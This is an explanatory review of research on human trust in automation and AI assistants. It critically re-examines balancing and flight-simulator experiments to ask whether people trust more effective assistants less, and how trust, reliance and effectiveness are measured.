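# User trust and the measured effectiveness of AI assistants: what aviation research explains

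## Trust, reliance and effectiveness, and how each is measured

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "trust in automation" for a topic that covers when people depend on an automatic system, when they refuse to, and whether they are right. Much of the early work dealt with aircraft cockpits and the control rooms of industrial plants, and researchers have since applied the same ideas to AI systems that give advice, answer questions or carry out tasks. Asking users to rate an AI assistant is easier than measuring whether it helped them, but a rating is a good substitute only if people trust the assistants that help them.

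People sometimes seem to trust a more effective AI assistant less. Pilots who lose their sense of orientation can lose control of the aircraft, and *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (Mannan, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) studied a laboratory version of this problem, in which people balanced an unstable display while an AI assistant suggested corrections. The paper reported that assistants trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) were more effective than assistants trained on human behaviour, but that participants trusted the reinforcement-learning assistants less. Whether it is a paradox for people to put less trust in an assistant that reduces crashes depends on what "effective" and "trusted" mean and how the experimenter measured each.

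### Five quantities that can come apart

Trust is an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an assistant will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose if it doesn't. This definition comes from *Trust in automation*, an influential review by Lee and See (2004). Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. The supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* list eleven definitions from a sample of 80 papers. Lee and See's is the most common, but it appears in only nine of the papers.

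Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether a person follows, ignores or overrides the assistant. Lee and See separate it from trust, which they treat as an attitude. Beliefs about a system shape that attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People who are confident in their own skill also tend to keep control themselves. If trust meant reliance, researchers could not ask why people sometimes don't use systems they trust. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) make the same distinction in *Plan-Then-Execute*, a study of 248 people who used AI agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights. They describe trust and reliance as closely related, but say neither directly reflects the other.

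The other three quantities concern results. Solo performance is how well the assistant does the task by itself. Team performance is how well a person and the assistant do the task together. Effectiveness is how much better the person does with the assistant than without it.

Trust, reliance and effectiveness can diverge widely. Suppose a pilot flying unaided crashes in 20 of every 100 simulated landings, then tries two assistants.

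| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 100 landings, assistant flying alone | 2 | 8 |
| Crashes per 100 landings, pilot with assistant | 14 | 9 |
| Effectiveness (crashes avoided, out of 20) | 6 | 11 |
| Share of advice the pilot follows | 40% | 70% |
| Pilot's trust rating, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |

Assistant A flies better than Assistant B. The pilot has watched A land and trusts it, but its advice often comes too late to act on. B gives its corrections early and in small steps, so the pilot follows them despite not thinking highly of B. A buyer choosing by solo performance or trust rating would pick A, although B prevents nearly twice as many crashes. Team performance must also be kept separate from effectiveness, because it depends on the person. An expert who crashes in 5 out of 100 landings with or without B performs better with B than the first pilot does, even though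 B does not reduce the expert's crashes.

In real cases too, strong parts do not always make the strongest team. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) recall a 2005 chess tournament for teams of people and computers. The winning team had three fairly weak laptops and an amateur's close knowledge of where the programs went wrong, but no grandmaster and not the most advanced program. One tournament is only an anecdote, but it shows why testing an assistant alone cannot replace testing it with its users.

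### How trust forms and feeds back into use

Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, its reliability and its ability to do the task. Process is how it works and whether its methods seem suited to the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use matches that intention. A pilot might trust an autopilot because it has held altitude on every previous flight, because its control rules make sense, or because the manufacturer designed it for this phase of flight.

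People also infer one kind of information from another, and trust suffers when the inferences conflict. This matters for the balancing case because an assistant can have an excellent record and still lose trust if its method looks wrong. Lee and See note that automation can lose an operator's trust by behaving contrary to expectations, even when it performs well. People also don't form trust by reasoning alone. They judge a system by the category it seems to belong to, and they have feelings about it. According to Lee and See, these feelings influence the reasoning more than the reverse.

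A person who distrusts a system tends not to use it, so they see little of what it can do and have no reason to trust it more. Two operators who start with slightly different attitudes can therefore end up with one leaving the automation on and the other working entirely by hand. This effect is strongest for automation that acts, such as a controller that runs a pump, because nobody can watch it work while it is off. When a system only gives advice, a person can ignore a suggestion and still see whether it was right.

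Hobbs and Li give an aviation example of why this loop matters. They credit the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter, which takes the controls when a crash is imminent, with saving 13 pilots. But one pilot in a study of trust in such a system thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off, which would leave them without its protection however well it performs on its own.

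Lee and See also describe the timing. Trust falls after a fault and recovers gradually, and a first-order differential equation fits the pattern. In its simplest form,

dT/dt = (P − T) / τ,

where T is current trust, P is the level of trust that the automation's present performance would support, and τ is a time constant, a measure of how slowly trust adjusts. With a τ of ten minutes, about 37% of the trust lost to a fault would still be missing ten minutes after a repair, and about 5% after half an hour. In work by Lee and Moray, a time-series equation of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. A rating taken soon after a fault may therefore describe the system as it was. Recovery can also stop short, since operators who have switched to manual control no longer see the repaired automation working.

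The evidence for this account is less settled than its influence suggests. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, ran two experiments on a simulated industrial process and found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that did not affect overall performance. But when a different team, Lee and colleagues, repeated the work in 2021 with a simulated pasteurising plant, they obtained inconsistent data patterns, which FORRT's database of replications records as a failure to replicate. The loop remains a sensible hypothesis about how trust and use interact, but the strength of the link needs to be measured in each new setting.

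### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Most of the vocabulary for describing whether a pattern of reliance is a mistake comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can show up as a failure to monitor the system or as a biased decision. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use, and they name false alarms as a common cause. *Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people around it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

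Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. Misuse occurred on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed disuse when they rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), describes both failures as frequent.

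Behaviour alone doesn't show whether either label applies. Ignoring an assistant is disuse only if the assistant would have helped, and finding that out requires measuring its effectiveness. The category of abuse matters for a similar reason. Users may be right to give a low rating if a designer has made their job worse, even when the machine's advice is good.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the assistant's reliability. In another invented example, a person answers 80% of questions correctly unaided and can use two assistants, C and D. Assistant C is right 60% of the time, but the person believes it is right 90% of the time, so they over-trust it by 30 percentage points. Assistant D is right 95% of the time, but the person believes it is right 70% of the time, so they under-trust it by 25 points. The person therefore adopts all of C's answers and drops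 from 80% correct to 60%. They ignore D's answers and stay at 80%, 15 points below what they would score by adopting them. The person trusts the worse assistant more, as in the balancing case, but here the cause is entirely mistaken beliefs about accuracy.

Lee and See add two refinements, *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who rates their trust in three assistants at 70, 72 and 74 when the assistants are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time has poor resolution, even though the order is correct. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment, rather than applying to the system as a whole. A user with high specificity might trust an assistant's arithmetic and doubt its legal advice.

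Researchers have not applied the idea consistently. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) trace calibration research back to a 1987 model by Bonnie Muir. They find no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and frequent confusion between appropriate trust and appropriate reliance. Units are another difficulty. In the example above, trust and reliability are both percentages, so one can be subtracted from the other, but nobody knows what score on a seven-point questionnaire corresponds to 95% reliability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed attempts to improve calibration and found that the way researchers measured it often limited what their results could mean.

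Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee a good result either. He et al. cite earlier work in which it was not enough on its own to improve decisions made with AI. The person must also be able to judge some cases better than the AI does. A pilot who knows exactly when an assistant's advice is poor gains little from knowing it if the pilot's own judgement is also poor at those moments.

### The instruments and what they miss

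Muir's questionnaire, on which Mannan and colleagues based their survey, has four questions, each answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). They cover how well the person can predict the system's behaviour from moment to moment, how much they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with future situations, and how much they trust it overall. Averaging the answers can hide the one that matters. One assistant might score 3 for predictability, 9 for doing its job and 6 for faith, while another scores 6 on all three. Both average 6 on these questions, but the first assistant works in an unfamiliar way, and its low predictability score need not reflect any errors.

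Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a longer alternative in 2000, with twelve statements rated on a seven-point scale. Five are negative, including the statements that the system is deceptive and that it behaves in an underhanded way. Such items may suit a conversational assistant better than one that displays a left or right arrow. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of human-robot interaction questionnaires, criticises the scale's developers for not reporting how they turned their initial list of words into statements and for using a non-standard statistical analysis. These problems call for caution about what the total score represents, but they do not show that the scores are wrong.

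Many experimenters instead ask a single question, usually some version of "how much do you trust it?" Answering takes seconds, so they can repeat the question during a task and track how trust changes. But they can't tell from the score alone why trust fell, and they have no other answers to offset a careless one.

All of these depend on how well people can report an attitude, and on when they report it. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) plots how the trust of two test pilots and three engineers rose and fell across flights. The curves look continuous, but the participants used recordings to reconstruct their trust afterwards, when they knew how each flight had ended.

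In a forced choice, the person tries two assistants and picks one. This avoids the problem that people with the same opinion may give different ratings. However, the choice doesn't show how strong the preference is, and the person may distrust both assistants. The order of presentation also matters. Mannan and colleagues always presented an assistant's fine-tuned version second, so a preference for it could partly reflect practice.

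Counts of advice followed measure reliance, but they are less objective than they look. The simplest is the share of suggestions that the person followed, but people sometimes do what the assistant suggests because they were about to do it anyway. When there are only two directions to choose from, a person who ignored the assistant and moved at random would match its suggestions about half the time. Mannan and colleagues could only estimate compliance, by counting movements in the suggested direction within 450 milliseconds. If the task is slow enough, the experimenter can record the person's own answer before showing the advice, and count the changes. Even then, the share combines following good advice with following bad advice, and an experimenter has to report the two separately to detect misuse. Counts of responses to warnings also leave out people's reliance on the system when they do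 nothing because no warning has sounded.

Measuring an assistant's effectiveness requires comparing aided with unaided performance, either in the same people or between randomly assigned groups. If the same people always do the unaided trials first, improvement from practice can be mistaken for an effect of the assistant. The result also depends on what is measured. An assistant that prevents crashes by making large, fast corrections will score well on crashes but poorly on smoothness.

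### Three different gaps

People who say that users distrust what helps them may have any of three findings in mind, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that better assistants are trusted less is about how assistants rank, so supporting it requires effectiveness and trust scores for the same assistants from comparable users. An assistant's solo performance is not a substitute for its effectiveness with users. In the table of invented landings, B is the more effective assistant but gets the lower trust score. An experimenter who tested the assistants only by themselves would have ranked A first on both performance and trust, and found no gap between the two.

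*Better teams liked less* is a claim about ways of working together. For example, a pilot might land more safely with an assistant that takes over the final approach than with one that only advises, but prefer the adviser because it leaves the flying to the pilot. The pilot may still trust the first assistant completely, in which case a trust questionnaire would not reveal the preference. The experimenter would have to ask about enjoyment, or about which arrangement the pilot would choose again.

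*Stated trust that does not match use* can be identified by comparing what a person says with what they do, without performance data. Lee and See cite a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disuse the automated aids. In the balancing experiment, participants likewise preferred the fine-tuned assistants but followed them slightly less. In the flight tests that Wang and colleagues analysed, a pilot sometimes took over while taxiing because the automation accelerated and braked too gently, although the pilot's trust stayed roughly steady. The pilot took over out of impatience, but a record of the interventions alone would have suggested distrust.

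## The experiments behind the claim: balancing and simulated flight

In the 2024 balancing experiment, the evidence that reinforcement-learning assistants were more effective comes mainly from one session. The evidence that people trusted them less comes from another session a week later, when each participant had a different assistant. Whether the two findings can be combined depends on how Mannan and colleagues set up the task, chose the assistants and collected the ratings.

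### The balancing task

An inverted pendulum has its weight above its pivot, like a broom standing on someone's palm, and it falls unless someone keeps correcting it. In the experiment it moved according to the equation

θ̈ = k sin θ,

where θ is the angle from the balance point, θ̈ is the angular acceleration and k is 600 degrees per second squared. At a tilt of 5 degrees the pendulum accelerates away from balance at about 52 degrees per second squared, and at 30 degrees it accelerates at 300. Participants steered it with a joystick, and a tilt of 60 degrees counted as a crash.

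In the original, physical version of the task, researchers at Brandeis University strapped blindfolded people into a motorised chair that behaved like this pendulum. The participants lay on their backs so that gravity gave no clue to how far they had rolled. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Crash Prediction Using Deep Learning in a Disorienting Spaceflight Analog Balancing Task* that 90% of participants in the chair reported disorientation and all of them drifted away from the balance point. Mannan and colleagues used a screen version with the same physics. A disc of dots rotates, but only half the dots move together from one frame to the next, while the rest jump at random. People can see how fast the disc is turning but struggle to tell how far it has turned.

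The assistants did not have this problem, because they received the angle and speed as numbers. They could be right about which way to push when the participant was wrong.

An assistant gave its advice as an arrow pointing left or right. The arrow appeared when the tilt passed 15 degrees, or when it passed 12 degrees and a separate crash predictor estimated the chance of a crash at 80% or more. That threshold was set high to limit false alarms. Wang and colleagues had built the predictor to warn of crashes 800 milliseconds ahead. They calculated that responding immediately to its warnings could prevent 80.7% of crashes, but that this fell to 30.3% after allowing about 400 milliseconds for human reactions, so even a correct arrow can come too late to help.

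### Choosing the assistants with simulated pilots

Mannan and colleagues started with 26 candidate assistants. Five learned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty whenever the tilt exceeded 30 degrees. Two of these, in their standard form, learned to rotate straight to the balance point and stay there. The other 21 learned to imitate recordings of people balancing in the chair, and most of them picked up human habits such as wobbling and making short, intermittent corrections.

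To test so many candidates, the researchers built six simulated pilots, called digital twins, which were neural networks trained to match the balancing skill of particular groups of people. Each one accepted 80% of an assistant's suggestions, after a delay of about 0.4 seconds and with some random error. Every candidate helped every simulated pilot through three 30-second trials, for 468 trials in all. The researchers then tested the five best assistants with human participants.

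The table gives the results for those five. SAC (soft actor-critic) and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) and LSTM (long short-term memory) are types of neural network. The figures for balancing alone come from *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks* (Mannan, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that adds data to the 2024 paper. The last column gives totals for all six simulated pilots, who crashed 123 times without help.

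| Assistant | How it learned | Crashes alone, in 90 seconds | Simulated pilots' crashes with its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-AIRL | Reinforcement learning, with a reward inferred from human recordings | 0 | 37 |
| SAC | Reinforcement learning | 0 | 48 |
| DDPG | Reinforcement learning | 0 | 55 |
| MLP | Human recordings | 0 | 91 |
| LSTM | Human recordings | 8 | 125 |

In simulation, the reinforcement-learning assistants were clearly more effective. The LSTM did not reduce the total number of crashes, and it qualified because it improved at least one other measure. The MLP never crashed when balancing alone, but it prevented fewer than half as many crashes as any of the three reinforcement-learning assistants. Mannan notes that another MLP, which was not among the five, was arguably the best candidate when balancing alone but was not the best assistant for any of the simulated pilots.

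However, the simulation could not reveal anything about trust, because a simulated pilot followed 80% of the advice whoever gave it and never hesitated when an arrow looked wrong.

### Twenty people and two sessions

The researchers randomly assigned twenty adults to five assistants, four to each. In the first session, each person balanced alone for three 30-second trials and then did three more with arrows. In another three trials, the assistant did the balancing while the person watched and used the joystick to indicate corrections.

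The researchers recorded every moment when the person and the assistant chose to move in opposite directions. They then fine-tuned the assistants by training each one a little further on these disagreements. About a week later, the participants returned and balanced alone again, then with a different type of assistant than before, and finally with the fine-tuned version of that second assistant. Nobody told them which version was which.

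In the first session, the reinforcement-learning assistants reduced crashes more than the two assistants trained on human recordings. The paper shows this in a bar chart but doesn't give the number of crashes or a statistical test of the difference. After fine-tuning, this advantage often disappeared or reversed, and the assistants trained on human recordings were often better at reducing speed and oscillation. DDPG tended to make people swing faster, and fine-tuning made this worse. The description "more effective" therefore applies only to how well the original reinforcement-learning assistants reduced crashes in the first session.

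Mannan and colleagues also combined several measures, including crashes, distance from the balance point and recoveries from large tilts, into a single score. Scores in the second session did not differ significantly between balancing alone and balancing with the first assistant (p = 0.37). The researchers present this as evidence that participants had not simply improved with practice. But only one of the two sets of trials was aided, so the same test also failed to detect any overall benefit from the assistance. Twenty people may be too few to reveal a modest benefit, especially if some assistants helped and others hindered. Even so, the human results are much weaker than the simulated ones.

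The next table shows how people responded to each assistant. The disagreements are from the first session, the share of advice followed is an average over all aided trials, and the last three columns are from the second session. "High trust" includes answers of high, very high and complete trust.

| Assistant | Average disagreements | Advice followed | Said it improved their performance, before fine-tuning | High trust before fine-tuning | High trust after fine-tuning |
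|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 69 | 43% | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| SAC-AIRL | 59 | 51% | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| DDPG | 132 | 53% | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| MLP | 28 | 32% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| LSTM | 28 | 42% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

People disagreed with the reinforcement-learning assistants at least twice as often as with the others. Mannan and colleagues plausibly conclude that these assistants acted against human intuition. But the counts varied widely, and DDPG's standard deviation of 164 was larger than its average. The disagreements also don't show who was right, because the people making the corrections could not see the pendulum's position properly.

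Participants followed DDPG more than any other assistant, although they had disagreed with it most. Stated trust again did not match reliance, as participants followed the MLP least even though two of its four users reported high trust.

The exact percentages are harder to interpret because the dissertation describes them as shares of the whole trial, and arrows were on screen for only about 70% to 75% of it. If that description is right, people followed about 60% of the advice they saw, not the 44% the paper reports, and about 80% when the advice came from DDPG. DDPG ranks first and the MLP last on either reading.

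### Did people trust the better assistants less?

Only four people rated each assistant, so one person accounts for 25 percentage points in the paper's trust table. Grouping the assistants by type gives slightly larger samples. Before fine-tuning, 1 of the 12 people with a reinforcement-learning assistant reported high trust, compared with 4 of the 8 people with an assistant trained on human recordings. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11. After fine-tuning, the counts were 3 of 12 and 3 of 8, and the p-value rises to about 0.64.

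Counting only high trust discards information, and the full seven-point answers in the dissertation are more favorable to the claim. On that scale, where 4 means moderate trust, the reinforcement-learning assistants averaged 3.3 before fine-tuning and 3.7 after it, while the others averaged 4.4 and 4.6. The gap was about one point both times, in the direction the paper reports. A rank test gives p-values of about 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.2 after it, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. If the true difference were as large as 1 in 12 against 4 in 8, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 20 raters for each type of assistant.

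The paper also reports that people found the reinforcement-learning assistants less preferable, but the evidence for this is weaker because no participant chose between one of them and an assistant trained on human recordings. Instead, at the end of the second session, participants chose between the original and fine-tuned versions of the same assistant. Fourteen preferred the fine-tuned version, three preferred the original and three had no preference. That split is too uneven to attribute to chance, though the fixed order of the two versions may account for some of it.

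Whether people felt helped does not explain the trust ratings either. Before fine-tuning, half the users of each type said the assistant had improved their performance. Three of DDPG's four users said so, but none of them reported high trust. Only one of the LSTM's users said so, yet two reported high trust. If this pattern is real, people based their trust on something other than results, perhaps whether the arrows matched what they would have done.

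Mannan and colleagues conclude that people are more receptive to an assistant with a human-like strategy, even when the strategy is worse. The results for the five assistants do not fit this explanation neatly. SAC-AIRL inferred its reward from recordings of four skilled people, but none of its users reported high trust before fine-tuning. The MLP and the LSTM both learned from human recordings, and two of the four users of each reported high trust, but the two assistants balanced very differently. Working alone, the MLP moved the pendulum at an average of about 4 degrees per second, close to DDPG's 3, while the LSTM averaged 78. An assistant trained on human data does not necessarily behave like a person, and Mannan and colleagues did not ask participants how human-like the advice seemed.

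Fine-tuning was meant to bring the assistants closer to human intuition. The number of people with low trust fell from 8 of 20 to 5, but people followed slightly less of the advice. Mannan and Krishnaswamy (2025) later turned the procedure into a live demonstration in *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing*. A user balances alone and then with arrows. The AI then balances while the user corrects it, and the model trains on a laptop for about 30 seconds before trying again. The dots remain half random throughout so that the model learns from someone who is disoriented. This may make its advice more familiar, but it may also teach it the errors it was supposed to prevent. One user's swings became smaller with the arrows, but the demonstration includes no trust ratings or group results that could settle the question.

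### A flight simulator with 26 people

Mannan's dissertation also contains a new experiment with a harder task and a better design for comparing trust. Twenty-six people flew a simulated plane, seen from behind, and collected floating markers, or waypoints, in a fixed order. The plane flew at a constant speed, and participants controlled only its roll and pitch. Each condition lasted five minutes, and they rated each kind of help after using it.

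The simplest help was a three-dimensional arrow that pointed to the next waypoint without showing how to fly there. The second kind was a "ghost plane", a translucent aircraft that showed how an AI pilot would bank or pitch at that moment. This AI, a capable pilot trained by reinforcement learning, completed the full course seven times in a five-minute test.

Participants tried the arrow and the ghost plane in the first session, in varying order. Mannan then retrained the AI on the participants' own successful flights. When participants returned 7 to 10 days later, they flew with two versions of the retrained ghost plane. One was always visible, and the other, a "just-in-time" version, appeared only if a crash seemed likely within half a second or if the next waypoint had been out of view for more than 30 seconds.

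| Help | Average trust, 1–7 | Perceived effect on performance, 1–7 (4 = none) | Waypoints collected, compared with flying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 5.50 | 5.69 | Significantly more |
| Ghost plane | 3.73 | 4.04 | No significant change |
| Retrained ghost plane | 3.38 | 4.00 | No significant change |
| Retrained ghost plane, just in time | 4.00 | 4.65 | No significant change |

(The dissertation's discussion gives the arrow's trust score as 5.69, which is its score for perceived effect.)

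Trust closely followed perceived help. People trusted the arrow most and thought it helped most, and it was the only assistance that significantly increased the number of waypoints they collected, which was the main goal of the task. They rated the ghost plane's effect at almost exactly "none", and it did not significantly change their waypoint totals.

Practice may have inflated the arrow's benefit, because everyone flew alone before trying any assistance. Scores for flying alone also rose between sessions, though the rise fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). But people had just as much practice before using the ghost plane, which produced no significant gain in waypoints. Practice alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the arrow and the ghost plane.

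The ghost plane looks better on some measures of safety. In the first session, it reduced the plane's peak acceleration and the number of times people over-corrected the pitch. But it also led them to spend more time upside down and to push the joystick to its limits more often. None of the four kinds of help significantly changed the number of crashes.

Mannan then divided the participants by skill into 10 novices, 12 intermediates and 4 experts. The intermediates gained most from the ghost plane, collecting more waypoints, flying less aggressively and over-correcting less, but they gave the original ghost plane only about 4.0 for trust and the retrained one about 3.2. This is the closest the flight experiment comes to the 2024 claim, since the people who benefited most from the ghost plane did not trust it much. After the overall result proved disappointing, Mannan searched for a group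 that had benefited, so the intermediates' gain needs confirming with new participants.

The experts, by contrast, trusted the assistance more than the other groups did and thought it had helped them, although it often led them to reach fewer waypoints and crash more. These experts were the four most skilled participants in the sample, not professional pilots. With four people, the statistical test Mannan used cannot reach significance at the usual 5% level, even if all four change in the same direction.

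Another problem is that Mannan used the first solo flight both to determine who counted as an expert and as the baseline for judging the assistance in that session. Anyone who does unusually well on one flight, partly by luck, will probably do worse on the next with or without help. This experiment therefore cannot establish over-trust among experts, though the possibility is worth investigating.

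### Changing the help without improving the result

About 84% of participants preferred the just-in-time ghost plane to the always-visible one. They described the always-visible version as distracting and hard to follow, and said the just-in-time version left them more in control. But the two versions did not differ significantly in crashes or waypoints collected. Mannan takes this as evidence that people may prefer help that does not improve their performance.

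The preference is still sensible, because the two forms of help give the same result and one interferes less. The trust scores are more revealing, because the same AI produced both versions. Showing its advice only at certain moments raised average trust from 3.38 to 4.00, a significant difference (p = 0.005). Participants rated how much they trusted "the AI", but their answers also depended on when its advice appeared.

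Retraining did not work as intended. Mannan had expected that learning from human flights would make the AI more human-like and so more trusted. The dissertation compares the AI's flying with that of the expert participants using a statistical distance, where lower means more similar. The original AI scored 10.62 and the retrained one 11.56, so by this measure retraining made it less human-like. Another retrained version came closer to the experts, at 10.24, but completed only two courses instead of seven in five minutes.

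Mannan suggests that trust fell because similarity was lost. That is possible, but the fall from 3.73 to 3.38 was not statistically significant (p = 0.195), and the similarity scores come from a single short test of each AI. The arrow is a more serious problem for this explanation, because it had no flying style and people still trusted it far more than either ghost plane. Participants said that the arrow was easier to understand and that they had trouble staying lined up with the ghost.

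### Trusted cues that people could not fully use

Two studies with the motorised chair at Brandeis produced a different mismatch, in which trust stayed high while performance fell. The studies tested vibrating devices on participants' arms instead of AI. The devices buzzed on the side the chair had tilted towards, and the buzzing moved from the shoulder towards the wrist as the tilt grew. Participants could tell from the buzzing where they were, but had to decide for themselves how to move the joystick.

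The first study, *Vibrotactile feedback as a countermeasure for spatial disorientation* (Vimal, Panic and colleagues, 2023), compared three groups of ten people. Everyone practised balancing upright on the first day, when they could feel gravity, and balanced on their backs on the second. Two groups had the vibrating cues. One of these had also trained to find the balance point from the vibrations as it moved to unknown angles. The third group did the same training without cues.

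Believing that a signal is correct does not give someone the skill to act on it against their own senses. Both groups with cues trusted them, giving average ratings of 84% without the special training and 92% with it, and neither rating changed significantly when the participants became disoriented. But 90% of them said that the cues conflicted with their own sense of where they were. By the fourth block of trials on the second day, participants' positions typically varied around their average by 8.0 degrees for those with special training, 14.8 degrees for those with cues but no special training, and 20.4 degrees for those without cues. Vimal and colleagues concluded that the group with cues but no special training knew they were disoriented and trusted the cues, yet still could not rely on them.

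The second study, *The effect of vibrotactile feedback on performance, perception and trust* (Vimal, DiZio and Lackner, 2025), imitated the gravity of Earth, Mars and the Moon, as well as weightlessness, by tilting the chair back to different angles. Thirteen of the 26 participants had the vibrating cues. As gravity weakened, both groups crashed more often, strayed further from the balance point and felt more confused. Trust in the cues nevertheless stayed between 80% and 85%.

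The researchers describe this as a dissociation between trust and the effectiveness of the cues. The word "effectiveness" is misleading because performance got worse, while the cues' benefit, measured against the group without them, grew as gravity weakened. By the simulated weightless condition, people with cues also crashed significantly less often than people without them. Performance still fell because the task became harder faster than the cues could compensate.

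The steady trust ratings were also reasonable, because Vimal and colleagues had asked how far participants trusted the devices to indicate the balance point correctly, and the devices did so at every gravity level. A lower rating in weightlessness would have been less accurate. Ratings of usefulness barely changed while the real benefit grew, but they were already between 8 and 10 on a scale with a maximum of 10, so they had little room to rise.

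In a further experiment, 13 new participants used the cues for 16 trials in simulated lunar gravity. Their performance dropped at first, then returned to its Earth level on most measures. Trust dipped slightly at the start, though not significantly, and then recovered. Practice greatly improved how well people used the cues, but a trust questionnaire would have shown little of that improvement.

### What the experiments establish

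The balancing and flight experiments do not establish that people trust AI assistants less when they are more effective. The 2024 ratings suggest this, but they come from too few people, and the advantage in crashes that makes the ratings surprising did not last. The larger flight experiment suggests the opposite on its main measure. Its evidence for a gap between trust and effectiveness comes from one subgroup and one kind of help.

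The evidence is stronger that an assistant's own skill poorly predicts how much it will help. The MLP balanced without crashing but prevented relatively few crashes when it assisted simulated pilots, and an AI that could fly the whole course did not help people collect significantly more waypoints. The studies also show that trust ratings can change when only the timing of the advice changes, and can stay the same while people's performance falls or their skill with a device improves.

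None of these experiments properly tested the original claim. A proper test would require the same people to use both types of assistant in random order, with unaided trials in between, and to rate each assistant immediately after using it.

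## Whether better performance usually raises trust

People generally report more trust in a system that makes fewer errors. The low trust ratings in the balancing experiment would be an exception to this well-supported average if larger samples confirmed them. But many of the studies behind the average changed the error rate of a single system, while the balancing assistants also differed in how they moved the pendulum. The link between what people say about a system and what they achieve with it is much weaker when researchers compare different people or products.

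### Robots, automation and AI

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found ten papers with usable correlations and eleven with usable comparisons between groups. They counted reliability, false alarm rate and failure rate as "performance", so their results concern solo performance, not effectiveness.

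Across five studies and 607 people, a robot's performance had an average correlation of .34 with trust, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The average was .03 for attributes such as the robot's personality, its closeness to the person and how human it seemed.

The group comparisons use a different measure, *d*, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. Better performance raised trust by 0.71, which means that someone who used the better robot would report more trust than someone who used the worse one about 69% of the time. The 0.71 estimate comes from only two studies. Attributes had an effect of 0.47, based on eight studies, so in experiments a robot's manner also mattered.

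Results differ widely between studies. The five correlations between performance and trust average .34, with a reported variance of .43. If none were negative, the variance could not exceed about .28. Unless the published table contains an error, at least one correlation must have been negative.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the work from robots to automation in general, using 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Kaplan and colleagues then did the same for AI. In *Trust in AI*, a presentation of their findings, Hancock (2021) concluded that reliability was still critical to trust but called the research "threadbare". Hancock also warned that the model could be used to increase trust even in malevolent systems. That would be difficult if trust depended only on how well a system served its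 users.

The literature has grown since then. *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) pooled 592 effect sizes from 120 studies of trust in AI. Yu notes that researchers still disagree about how to define trust.

### Stated trust and actual use

Many of these researchers call reliance "dependence." In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 correlations between dependence and stated trust. The average was .15, and eight were negative.

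The highest correlation, .71, comes from Muir and Moray's experiments and is based on only six people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.24 to .97. Another of their correlations, also from six people, was −.16. Patton found a somewhat stronger relationship between trust and eye movements, with people who trusted the automation more tending to check it less (an average correlation of −.31).

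A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found a low average correlation between trust and dependence across people. But when experimenters made automation more reliable, both rose, and trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

These findings are compatible. Suppose three operators rate their trust in a system at 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and use it on 80%, 60% and 70% of occasions. The correlation between trust and use across the three operators is −.5. Engineers then reduce the system's error rate, and each operator's trust rises by one point and use by five percentage points. The correlation is still −.5.

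The people who trust automation most may not use it most, partly because people differ in self-confidence. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves.

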